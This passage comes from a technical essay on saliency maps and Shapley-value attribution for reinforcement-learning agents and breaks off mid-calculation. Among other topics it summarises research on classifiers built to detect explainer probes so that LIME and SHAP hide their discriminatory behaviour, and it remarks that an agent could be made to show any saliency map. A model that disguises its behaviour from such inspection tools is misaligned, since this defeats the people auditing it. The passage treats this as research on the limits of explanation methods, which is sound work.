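- The starting probability now depends on which piece the program removes. It is 0.881 for this piece, but 0.665 for a piece whose removal leaves all three moves available. Since Δp cannot exceed the starting probability, pieces on the same map have different maximum scores.
- SARFA ignores new moves. Suppose the removal opens a line for a rook and creates a move with a Q-value of 6. Stockfish would now play that move instead, but Δp is still 0 if the shared moves keep their Q-values.
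- A check may leave very few shared moves. If the explained move is the only one left, its probability is 100% before and after the removal. The score is then 0, even if the move has gone from winning to losing.

### The argument against unfamiliar inputs

Legality is only part of the problem when the agent is a neural network. The general argument against off-distribution states goes like this:

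1. A saliency score is a difference between the agent's output at the real state s and its output at an altered state s′.
2. Training constrains the output only at and near the states in the training data.
3. s′ is not near any of those states.
4. Therefore, the score may reflect arbitrary behaviour at s′ and not the feature's role at s.

The best argument I know of against using perturbed states that could never occur is in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), although the paper is about text classifiers. Suppose a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a method explains each label by replacing the word with a "mask" symbol that never appeared in training. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for that symbol. No training example directly influenced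 that output, which depends largely on the network's design and its random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, so they will misread this one.

### Gradients do not avoid the problem

The argument also applies to gradient methods, even though they use the slope of the output at the real state and don't need an altered one. The slope describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and most small changes to a screen's pixels produce an impossible image. Greydanus and colleagues objected to raw gradients for this reason.

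Training can determine a network's output on every screen that occurs in the game and still leave its derivative with respect to a pixel undetermined. Suppose a corner pixel x is black, with a value of 0, throughout a game. Two networks with outputs f(s) and f(s) + 100x then give the same output on every screen and play identically, but their derivatives with respect to x differ by 100.

Random weights can cause such differences. If a network's first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, ordinary gradient training leaves the weights for the black corner at their random starting values, because each update is proportional to the pixel's value, which is zero. So the corner's saliency is partly random. Atari networks typically reuse the same weights across the whole screen, which should make the effect weaker.

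### Networks sometimes extrapolate well

Neural networks are useful because they often give sensible outputs for inputs they have never seen, so the claim that training constrains the output only near familiar states is too strong as a general rule. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiment, for example, the A2C and PPO agents played about as well after the bricks changed colour, although the DQN agents did not.

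Witty and colleagues tested this in Amidar with a deep Q-network. They built a version of the game with an editable starting state and made small changes that weren't designed to trick the agent. In one example, filling in a single line segment reduced the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing any segments. The altered games weren't much harder, since agents trained on them from the start earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward.

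The network also consistently overestimated how much reward the agent would get from off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in normal play were small and roughly balanced. These overestimates can distort object-masking scores, which are based on the network's estimates. Suppose removing an object would reduce the agent's true return by 0.5, but the network's estimate falls by only 0.1. The object then gets a score of 0.1, which greatly understates how much the agent's success depends on it. SARFA would be less affected if the error were the same for every action.

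The Amidar results show that a change that looks trivial to a person can have a large effect on a network. However, poor play over a whole game doesn't prove that the network's output was bad in any one state, because early mistakes lead to further unfamiliar states.

Agents whose training was more varied, because each game began with 50 random actions, earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation: a policy trained on only a few states can learn to rely on accidental patterns, such as the background colour, while training on more states teaches it to ignore them.

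*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found similar differences when it compared the saliency maps of simulated control agents on normal and perturbed images. On perturbed images, ordinary agents' maps often lost the regions that mattered for the task, while the maps of an agent trained to respond consistently to both kinds of image kept them. How much training constrains the output at s′ therefore varies between agents, so researchers need to measure it for the agent they want to explain.

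### A mild blur can erase the ball

Defenders of blur saliency can reply that s′ is in fact close to s, because the blur only makes the ball's position less certain.

The blur used by Greydanus and colleagues nearly deletes the Pong ball but leaves the larger paddle visible. In their frames, the ball is about one pixel wide and two pixels tall, and a paddle is about two by eight. The blur reduces the contrast at the centre of the ball to about 3% of its original value, and at the centre of the paddle to about 21%.

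Pong has screens without a ball, but only for a moment after each point, so a network might respond to a blurred ball as if the rally had ended. That response would be sensible between points, but we would learn little from it about how the network uses the ball during a rally. An altered state can therefore mislead either because it is unlike any state the network has seen or because it resembles states from a different situation.

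The distance between two states should also depend on the network, not just the pixels. Witty and colleagues compared states by the activity they produced in the last hidden layer. The agent did worst in the altered games whose states were furthest from its training states by this measure. A researcher could run the same check on blurred frames before trusting a saliency map.

Training on altered states can also make them familiar to the network. Hase and colleagues supplemented the training data with texts that had most of their words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) applies the idea to Connect Four agents by hiding the colours of some pieces during training. This approach explains a differently trained network, so it does not help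 someone who wants to understand an agent they already have.

### Search engines are a partial exception

Stockfish can evaluate any legal chess position, however strange. Puri and colleagues used version 10, which scores positions with heuristics and searches through possible continuations. It has no training distribution, so the argument that perturbed positions fall outside one doesn't apply. If Stockfish 10's evaluation shows that white's bishop move no longer works without the knight, that is a competent judgement about a legal position.

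The comparison can still be poor. Hammersborg and Strümke argue that removing or moving a single piece often changes the whole nature of a position, which makes it hard to isolate that piece's contribution. The best plan on one board may be useless on another that differs by only one piece.

Newer versions of Stockfish, including the version 17.1 that Spinnato used, are also less of an exception because they evaluate positions with a neural network. Stockfish's search can correct some of the network's errors, but Spinnato allowed 5 seconds for the real position and only 0.1 seconds for each altered one, so some of the difference between the two evaluations may come from the shorter search.

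### When any input is fair

The most fundamental objection is that a network is a mathematical function, and its outputs for strange inputs are facts about that function. Hase and colleagues accept much of this. They write that when a single trained network's confidence falls, it unambiguously falls because someone replaced the features. A network trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different network.

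I think this is right, so the purpose of the map is crucial. If engineers want to know how a driving agent will react to dirt on its camera or to an attacker who edits pixels, they should test those inputs. But people mostly use saliency maps to explain why an agent acted as it did in a normal state. If smearing the ball changes the output, that is a fact about the network, but it shows that the agent moved up because of the ball only if the response to the smeared ball reflects something the network also does with ordinary balls.

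### Same behaviour, different attributions

If off-distribution outputs affect attributions, two models that behave identically on real data can get different explanations. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when a picture contains many random black pixels. A method that hides pixels by blackening them will give strange explanations for pictures of dogs, because the classifier still answers "dog" when parts of the dog are hidden.

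Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built classifiers with this kind of flaw. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Slack and colleagues started with a classifier f that used only a sensitive feature, such as race. They then trained a detector to tell real data from the altered copies, and combined f with a harmless classifier ψ:

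$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The combined classifier discriminates against real people but not on the inputs that LIME or SHAP uses to probe it. The table shows how often a single harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the top feature in the explanation, and how often the combined classifier agreed with f on real cases not seen in training.

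| Dataset | LIME fooled | Agreement with f | SHAP fooled | Agreement with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The result for LIME is very clear. The classifier made the same decisions as before on every real test case, and the explanations almost always pointed to the wrong feature. The evidence on SHAP is weaker. The attack on SHAP succeeded every time on the communities data, but the classifier it used disagreed with f in a quarter of real cases, so that classifier was discriminating less consistently as well as hiding its discrimination. The attack also needs a good detector. It fooled LIME reliably only when the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, exceeded about 0.8.

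In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar effect by adjusting a single network. They trained it to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its Shapley value for sex fell to zero under *marginal fill-in*, which replaces hidden features with values drawn independently of the visible ones.

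This result is more ambiguous than Slack and colleagues'. The second network may have stopped using the entry for sex and started inferring sex from other features. A score of zero would then correctly describe which features the network uses, but it would be a poor guide to whether its predictions favour one sex. Slack and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, still used race directly in every case it classified as real.

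Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which nobody tried to hide anything. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In normal points, all the features clustered around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores.

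With marginal fill-in, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even with hardly any noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. The fill-in caused these errors because combining half of a point near 0 with half of a point near 1 creates an outlier, so the method was comparing outliers with other outliers. *Conditional fill-in*, which draws hidden values to match the features still shown, made far fewer errors. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes both kinds of fill-in for explaining agents.

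Other families of methods are vulnerable too. Wäldchen and colleagues list successful manipulations of plain gradients, LIME, Shapley-based methods and layer-wise relevance propagation. Beylier and colleagues mainly used the last of these for their agents. Each manipulation replaces the model with another that agrees with it on real data but differs elsewhere.

These experiments used classifiers, but the trick isn't specific to classification. A developer could combine a detector for blurred patches with a second policy to get an agent that plays normally and produces any saliency map they like. Accidental errors are probably a bigger concern for most research on agents, since few researchers want to manipulate their own maps, but there is less direct evidence for these errors. Witty and colleagues found that their Amidar agent's network can make wrong estimates after small changes, but they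 did not test how this affects saliency maps.

### Masks that create features

Hiding part of an image can also create a feature that the image did not contain. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels that an image classifier still labels "bird" when random noise replaces the rest. For one photograph, four versions of the search selected pixels that formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the original. A simple gradient map of the same photograph did not show this head.

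This is possible because the noise is unrelated to the photograph, so the border between the noise and the kept pixels is visible. The search can keep a head-shaped piece of a plain black area and surround it with noise. The classifier then responds to a shape that the mask created. If the method filled the hidden pixels with values that matched the visible ones, it would probably surround black with more black, and the head shape would disappear.

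The same masks do very well on deletion scores, which rate a map by hiding pixels and measuring how the output changes. A map can therefore score well because its mask creates a feature that was not in the original input.

Greydanus and colleagues' blur is much less able to do this, because its mask always has the same round shape and no search adjusts it to get a particular output. Solid patches are riskier, particularly in games with simple graphics. A small pale square on a Pong screen looks like the ball, whereas on a photograph it would look like damage.

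## Correlated features scored one at a time

An altered state is often impossible because a program has changed one feature but not another that normally changes with it, as when it moves the Pong ball in only one of four frames. An agent can also get the same information from either of two correlated features, so a method that tests them one at a time may find that neither matters, that both do, or that only one does. We cannot tell which finding is right from the agent's behaviour in real states.

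### Dependence, interaction and causation

Let p^π(s) be the share of its time that an agent with policy π spends in state s. Two features i and j are *statistically dependent* if, for some of their values,

$$p^\pi(s_i, s_j) \neq p^\pi(s_i)\,p^\pi(s_j)$$

This means that knowing the value of one feature changes the odds for the other. The policy π matters because the dependence comes from the agent and the environment together. A Pong agent that follows the ball creates a strong correlation between the ball's height and its paddle's height, while an agent that moves at random creates almost none.

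*Interaction* is a property of the policy. Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If an agent opens a lock only when its key has the same colour, the two colours interact, even if the game picks them independently. The two white chess pieces that guard the same square also interact, since removing one matters only if the other is gone. Their positions need not be correlated from game to game.

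*Causation* is a property of the environment. One feature causes another if forcing a change in the first changes the second. In Pong, the ball's height determines where the opponent's paddle goes, but moving the paddle by editing the game's memory would not change the height of a ball flying away from it. Two features can also be dependent without either causing the other, like the readings of two thermometers in the same vat.

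Two features are *redundant* if they carry the same information in the states the agent visits, so that either one is enough to choose the action. Whether they get high or low scores depends on how the policy combines them.

### Two road signs

In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car navigates by road signs that show a direction and a distance. Its route has only two signs, (right, 10 miles) and then (left, 2 miles), and each makes up half of the states the car visits. The car always turns the way the sign points.

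Direction and distance are perfectly correlated here, and either is enough to choose the turn. To score them separately, a program has to show the car a sign that the car never otherwise encounters. Let a be the car's probability of turning right at (right, 2), and b its probability of turning right at (left, 10).

At the first junction, the car turns right with probability 1. Swapping only the direction produces (left, 10) and lowers the probability by 1 − b. Swapping only the distance produces (right, 2) and lowers it by 1 − a. At the second junction, the same calculation for the probability of turning left gives scores of a for direction and b for distance.

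| Response to unseen signs | Direction at (right, 10) | Distance at (right, 10) | Direction at (left, 2) | Distance at (left, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four cars drive identically on every real trip. The car in the first row uses only the arrow, and the car in the second row uses only the distance. The third car turns right if either the arrow or the distance suggests it. At the first junction, both clues suggest turning right, so the car still turns right when either one is swapped, and both look irrelevant. At the second junction, neither clue suggests turning right, so swapping either one makes the car turn right, and both look decisive. The fourth car turns right only if both clues suggest it, so both look decisive at the first junction and irrelevant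 at the second.

Averaging the scores over the two junctions doesn't help much. Direction's average is (1 + a − b)/2, which is 0.5 for both the third and the fourth car. Applying SARFA to the policy's probabilities gives the same zeros and ones as the table. With only two actions, the chosen action has one alternative, so the relevance term K is always 1.

Rewards cannot determine a and b because the car never collects a reward at either missing sign. The swaps are invalid because direction and distance are correlated, so the invalid-state problem and the correlation problem are the same in this example. If all four signs appeared on the car's routes, every swap would produce a real sign, and a and b would describe how the car drives. Beechey and colleagues avoid the missing signs by averaging over real states only, which gives direction and distance equal credit.

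The two problems can also occur separately. A smeared Pong ball is impossible whether or not features are correlated, and scoring the two chess pieces one at a time can understate the importance of each even if every altered position is legal.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

When features are redundant, real agents often rely on a stand-in for the feature their designers had in mind. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in Pong. Its agents are built so that people can read their decisions. A program lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as vertical distances, and a decision tree uses these to pick an action.

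The Pong agent's tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. A trained agent visits different states, but the correlation is probably similar because the game's code creates it.

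They then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. The readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks had seemed to be playing sensibly.

The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they could not show whether the agent looked at the paddle to aim past it, as a good player might, or used it to locate the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that such maps lead viewers to believe that the agent attends to all the relevant objects.

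The agents may have failed the invisible-paddle test partly because a Pong rally without a visible opponent never occurs in training. In a variation called LazyEnemy, each frame still shows an ordinary ball and two ordinary paddles. Whenever the ball travels towards the agent, a program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still and its height no longer reveals the ball's. Blüml and colleagues report that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance, which makes reliance on the opponent's height the more likely explanation.

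Delfosse and colleagues also trained readable agents without giving them the opponent's position. These agents averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agents that had it, and they could also play against an invisible opponent. The ball alone was therefore enough to play well, although the original agents had learned to use the opponent's position.

Redundancy might also explain why Greydanus and colleagues' Pong map showed so little saliency on the approaching ball. If their network could get the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, blurring only the ball or only the paddle would have little effect. They never blurred both together, so their maps cannot confirm this.

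### The coin in CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and headed for the end of the level. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, so the new levels had not simply confused them.

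Saliency maps had given a different impression in an earlier analysis of a published CoinRun agent, which found that the coin raised the agent's estimate of the state's value. When other researchers ran this agent in levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin like the rest. They also found that their own agent's value estimate rose far more when it was about to reach the wall at the end of the level than when the coin came into view. In the modified levels, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate.

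The analysis may have been correct about the original levels, where a coin on the screen meant that a reward was near. But it explained the value estimate, which an actor-critic agent doesn't use to choose its actions. A map of the policy might not have revealed the problem either. An agent that has learned to keep moving right follows a rule about actions, and no pixel on the screen corresponds to that rule. The map would highlight the obstacles the agent has to jump over, as it would for an agent pursuing the coin.

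### The brake light in imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. The simplest version trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

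Braking usually lasts for many frames, so in the recordings a lit brake light strongly predicts that the driver will brake in the next frame. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light. A network that brakes only when the light is on will match the driver in almost every frame, failing only in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off. On the road this failure is disastrous, because the light now depends on the network's own braking, so the light never comes on and the network never brakes.

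The correlation held under the expert's policy but not under the imitator's. In the Pong case, by contrast, the shortcut keeps working until someone changes the game.

De Haan and colleagues use the brake light only as an illustration. In their experiments, they gave some imitators the previous action as an extra input, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number printed on the screen. In Pong, imitators given this number predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than those without it, but scored fewer points when they played. An earlier driving study they cite found the same pattern. Networks given the car's past positions predicted the driver's behavior better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for networks without this information, although the counts varied widely.

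De Haan and colleagues did not draw saliency maps for these agents. A map could be useful here, because anyone who knows that braking turns on the brake light would be suspicious of a bright spot on it. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) provides the closest evidence. It shows that while an imitator played the racing game Enduro, its network was most active around its own car and the scoreboard, and not around the approaching cars. An imitator trained with a method designed to prevent such shortcuts also responded to the approaching cars, and scored 523 instead of 241 in the version of the game that shows the previous action on the screen.

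These maps are consistent with the diagnosis, but they show activity inside the network, which is not the same as influence on the action. A viewer also has to know already that approaching cars matter to notice what is missing, and in a less familiar task nobody may notice.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this problem an ongoing hazard of imitation learning and adds examples from robotics, such as robots that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, no one has shown that the specific fix for one of these cases works for another.

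### Searching for harmful correlations with ReCCoVER

de Haan and colleagues repaired their imitators by training one network to work with any subset of the features. A mask G contains a 1 for each feature the network may use and a 0 for each feature it may not:

$$\pi_G(s) = f(s \odot G,\; G)$$

During training, the program repeatedly picks a mask at random, so the network learns a policy for every subset. The program then plays the game with different masks and keeps the one that earns the most reward. In Pong, this procedure kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number.

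Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, use the same kind of network to check an agent that has already learned from rewards. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the agent's critical states, defined as states with a higher value than any state the agent can reach in one step. These are usually moments just before a large reward.
2. Train a second network on random subsets of the features.
3. In each critical state, force one feature to a different value, and keep the altered state if it is sufficiently new to the agent.
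4. Start the game from the altered state and let both the original agent and the subset policies play for a few steps.
5. Flag the critical state if a subset policy earns much more than the original agent.

The novelty of a state is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent visited it in the collected data, or 1 if it never did. Gajcin and Dusparic require a novelty above 0.9, which only states with at most one visit can reach. ReCCoVER is thus designed to search for the unfamiliar states that a saliency map should avoid. This is reasonable because its purpose is to test whether the agent will fail when a correlation breaks, rather than to explain the agent's action in the original state. The comparison in the last step prevents the method from flagging states where the altered game is impossible, since every policy fails in them.

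One test of ReCCoVER used a taxi that collects a passenger in a small grid world and drives to a destination. The agent trained with random values in place of the real destination, so it had to rely on an added description of the passenger that was strongly correlated with the destination. ReCCoVER identified 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In the flagged states, a policy that ignored the description did much better.

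In the other test, a car followed another vehicle to a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic trained the car's agent to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, the one at the light, where the agent drove through a red light when the vehicle in front did. After they retrained each agent to use the recommended features in the problem states, ReCCoVER flagged nothing.

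This is more useful than a saliency map in one way, because it shows whether relying on a feature does harm. It also accounts for features that are useful in one state and misleading in another. For example, the car needs to know what the vehicle in front is doing to avoid a collision, but should ignore it at a red light.

The evidence is limited, however. Gajcin and Dusparic created both faults on purpose and knew what the method should find. They considered only four of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi's five features, and worked out by hand which areas of the game needed different features. The method also requires a simulator that can start from an altered state and calculate the correct rewards. For the road signs, someone would first have to decide where the destination is when the sign shows (right, 2).

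### Breaking correlations during training

Another approach is to weaken the correlations before the agent learns from them. *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this by giving some training examples more weight than others. In the paper's example, a robot has to grasp objects, and the heavier ones are usually lower down. The robot may then learn to adjust its grip to how high an object is placed instead of how heavy it is. Giving more weight to the rare examples of heavy objects in high places reduces this correlation.

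Removing every correlation among many features is difficult with limited data, so the method concentrates on features that differ between training environments. It trains a classifier to recognise which environment an image came from, and uses the gradient of the classifier's output to see which features it relies on. These features are values that the network extracts from the image, not individual pixels. The method then chooses the example weights w that minimise

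$$\sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, \lVert \hat\Sigma_{ij;w} \rVert^2$$

Here p_i is high if the classifier relies strongly on feature i, and Σ̂_ij;w measures the dependence between features i and j in the weighted data. The method first passes each feature through a set of random cosine functions to capture nonlinear dependence.

This method's saliency map explains the classifier, so it can show that the background or the length of a robot's arm changes between environments, but not whether the agent's policy uses either one.

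Huang and colleagues tested the agents on simulated control tasks. The table gives total reward over five tasks for their method and for the best of the five alternatives they tried.

| Change between training and testing | Their method | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 3,929.5 | 3,734.9 | 5% |
| New robot settings within the training range | 2,273.4 | 1,975.6 | 15% |
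| New robot settings outside the training range | 2,253.1 | 1,857.6 | 21% |

The advantage is largest where the changed feature should affect the agent's actions, which suggests that the agent has learned how to use that feature. Training on the weighted data without the classifier's guidance worked much worse. On some tasks, though, the lead over the best alternative was small compared with the variation between training runs.

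Weighting can only work if the data contain some examples that break the correlation. It would not help in the road-sign example, because the arrow still points right exactly when the distance is 10, however much weight (right, 10) gets relative to (left, 2). The car would have to encounter at least one of the missing signs. Weighting also produces a new agent instead of explaining an existing one.

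### Changing groups of features together

Many saliency methods already change correlated pixels together, by blurring a patch or masking a whole object. They could also change objects or readings together when these carry the same information.

At the first road sign, swapping direction and distance together turns (right, 10) into (left, 2). This is a real sign, and the probability of turning right falls by 1, whatever a and b are. The result is reliable, but it shows only that the car's choice depends on the sign, not how much direction and distance each contribute.

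Comparing the joint change with the two separate changes gives a measure of how the features interact at this sign:

$$1 - (1-b) - (1-a) = a + b - 1$$

The result is 1 for the car that needs either clue to turn right, −1 for the car that needs both, and 0 for the cars that use only one feature. A program can therefore detect that either of two features is enough, even when both score zero. But the calculation again uses inputs with missing signs, so it describes the network's response to those inputs and adds no information about real trips.

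The number of possible groups also grows quickly. A chessboard has 64 squares and 2,016 pairs of squares, and redundancy can involve more than two features, so in practice someone has to choose which features to group together.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* automates this choice for images. Its program learns codes for the visual elements of a game, and parts of the image that look alike tend to share a code. During training, it randomly hides all the parts with the same code at once, so that the imitator cannot depend on any one object. On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the imitator's average score was 106% of a human's, compared with 73% for ordinary imitation. Hiding individual units of the network at random gave 79%, and hiding random blocks gave 92%. One likely reason that hiding individual units helped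 less is that their neighbours still carry the same information.

Grouping by appearance can miss correlated features. Pong's ball and the opponent's paddle look different, so they would probably get different codes even though their vertical positions are 99.6% correlated. Grouping features by measured correlation would put the two together, but hiding both would leave a screen that never occurs during a rally. Changing a group avoids an invalid state only if the new values could occur together and alongside everything left unchanged.

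### Modelling what causes what

If a program knows how features affect one another, it can change one and update the others to match. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a score based on this idea. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Given the graph, the program learns from recorded data how each variable depends on its causes:

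$$V_i = f_i(\text{causes of } V_i) + U_i$$

U_i stands for everything the causes don't explain, such as chance or hidden conditions. To explain an action a, the program works out the value of each U_i in the actual state. It then raises one feature by a small amount δ, uses the same U values to recalculate the features that depend on it, and finds the new action a′. The feature's importance is |a′ − a|/δ.

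One example is a car that has to reach an obstacle as quickly as possible and stop just before it. The state contains the car's speed, its distance from the start and its distance to the end. The best policy accelerates as hard as possible until the distance to the end reaches a critical value, then brakes as hard as possible. It never uses the distance from the start, so an ordinary saliency map gives that feature a score of zero. In the causal model, moving the car further from the start also brings it closer to the end. Both distances then reach the same peak importance, 0.502, around when the car begins to brake.

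Updating the other distance avoids an impossible state in which the two distances don't add up to the length of the road. But the score then measures how the action would change if the car were somewhere else, including effects that pass through other features. An ordinary saliency map measures which inputs the policy responds to directly.

This difference matters for finding shortcuts. In Pong, raising the ball would soon raise the opponent's paddle. An agent that looked only at that paddle would then move its own, so a causal score that followed these effects over a few frames would give the ball high importance, as if the agent were watching it. Comparing the causal and direct scores would be more informative, because high causal importance with no direct effect suggests that the agent uses a correlated feature instead.

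The graph for the road signs needs to include the car's location, because direction and distance both depend on it and neither causes the other. Without the location, a program could change the arrow alone and produce one of the missing signs. With it, moving the car from one junction to the other changes both features correctly. Wang and colleagues' method can score such a variable even if the agent never observes it. In one of their tests, it scores the effect of rainfall on an irrigation agent that has no rainfall reading. For the road signs, though, a score for the location would not show which part of the sign the car reads.

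The method depends heavily on the graph, which Wang and colleagues assume is known, either from expert knowledge or from a separate program that infers causes from data. A missing arrow can bring back impossible states, and an inaccurate f_i gives the wrong values for the features it updates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work poorly on images, where very many features interact in complicated ways. Their tests used small sets of features, such as speed, humidity or the cards in blackjack.

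## Two meanings of importance: what the policy reads and what predicts its action

Wang, Meng and colleagues' causal score gives high importance to a car's distance from the start, although the policy never uses that distance. Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. A feature can be important because the policy uses it, or because knowing it lets someone predict the policy's action. When features are correlated, a feature can be important in one sense but not the other. Researchers have mostly argued about this in terms of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

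### Dividing credit among players

Beechey and colleagues introduce the method with the example of a parliament of 100 members, where a vote passes by simple majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties together can pass a vote, and no party can do so alone.

Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time. The party that turns a losing coalition into a winning one gets the credit, and this is always the second party to join. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and Party C has as much voting power as the others despite its 2 seats.

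In general, a *characteristic function* v gives the outcome v(C) that any group of players C would achieve without the rest. With n players in a set F, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the amount player i adds by joining group C. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the players in C come before i.

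Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between the outcome with all players and the outcome with none.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, each player's credits add up too.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets no credit.

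Nullity has to be a separate requirement. Beechey and colleagues write that it follows from the other three axioms, but splitting the outcome equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, and it would give a party with no seats the same credit as everyone else. Much of the dispute is about how to apply nullity to a model.

### Turning a policy into a game

To explain an action, Beechey and colleagues treat the features of the state as the players and the action's probability as the outcome. The characteristic function then gives the probability of the action if the agent knew only some of the features. The policy can't provide this probability because it needs a complete state as input, so someone has to choose how to define it.

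The axioms determine how to divide the credit only after that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways researchers have made this choice and show that they give very different results. They argue that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless as a reason to trust any particular one.

Beechey and colleagues consider training new policies that receive fewer features, but those policies would solve a different problem and might not resemble the original. They also consider a special symbol for "unknown", but an agent that wasn't trained with the symbol can't be expected to interpret it correctly. That leaves two common options that work on an existing policy.

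*Marginal fill-in* keeps the known features of state s and takes the hidden ones from a randomly chosen visited state s′. It runs the policy on the mixture and averages over many choices of s′:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\;\pi(a \mid s_C,\, s'_{\bar C})$$

Here s_C contains the known features, s′_C̄ contains the hidden ones, and p^π(s′) is the share of time the agent spends in s′.

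*Conditional fill-in* uses only visited states that match the known features, and runs the policy on each of them unchanged:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\;\pi(a \mid s')$$

Unlike conditional fill-in, marginal fill-in can therefore create states that never occur. If the features are independent, the values of the kept features don't affect the distribution of the filled-in ones, so the two methods give the same result.

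### The road sign, calculated both ways

The self-driving car that encounters only the signs (right, 10) and (left, 2) shows how much the two meanings of importance can differ. As before, a is its probability of turning right at the missing sign (right, 2), and b is its probability of turning right at (left, 10). The action to explain is the right turn at (right, 10).

If only the direction is known, marginal fill-in combines "right" with a distance that is 10 half the time and 2 half the time. The car turns right with probability 1 in the first case and a in the second, so the average is (1 + a)/2. Knowing only the distance gives (1 + b)/2 in the same way. With conditional fill-in, either feature alone gives a probability of 1, because (right, 10) is the only visited sign that points right and the only one that shows 10 miles.

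| Known features | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Direction | (1 + a)/2 | 1 |
| Distance | (1 + b)/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders, so direction's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{dir}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{dir}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{dist})\big]$$

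Marginal fill-in gives

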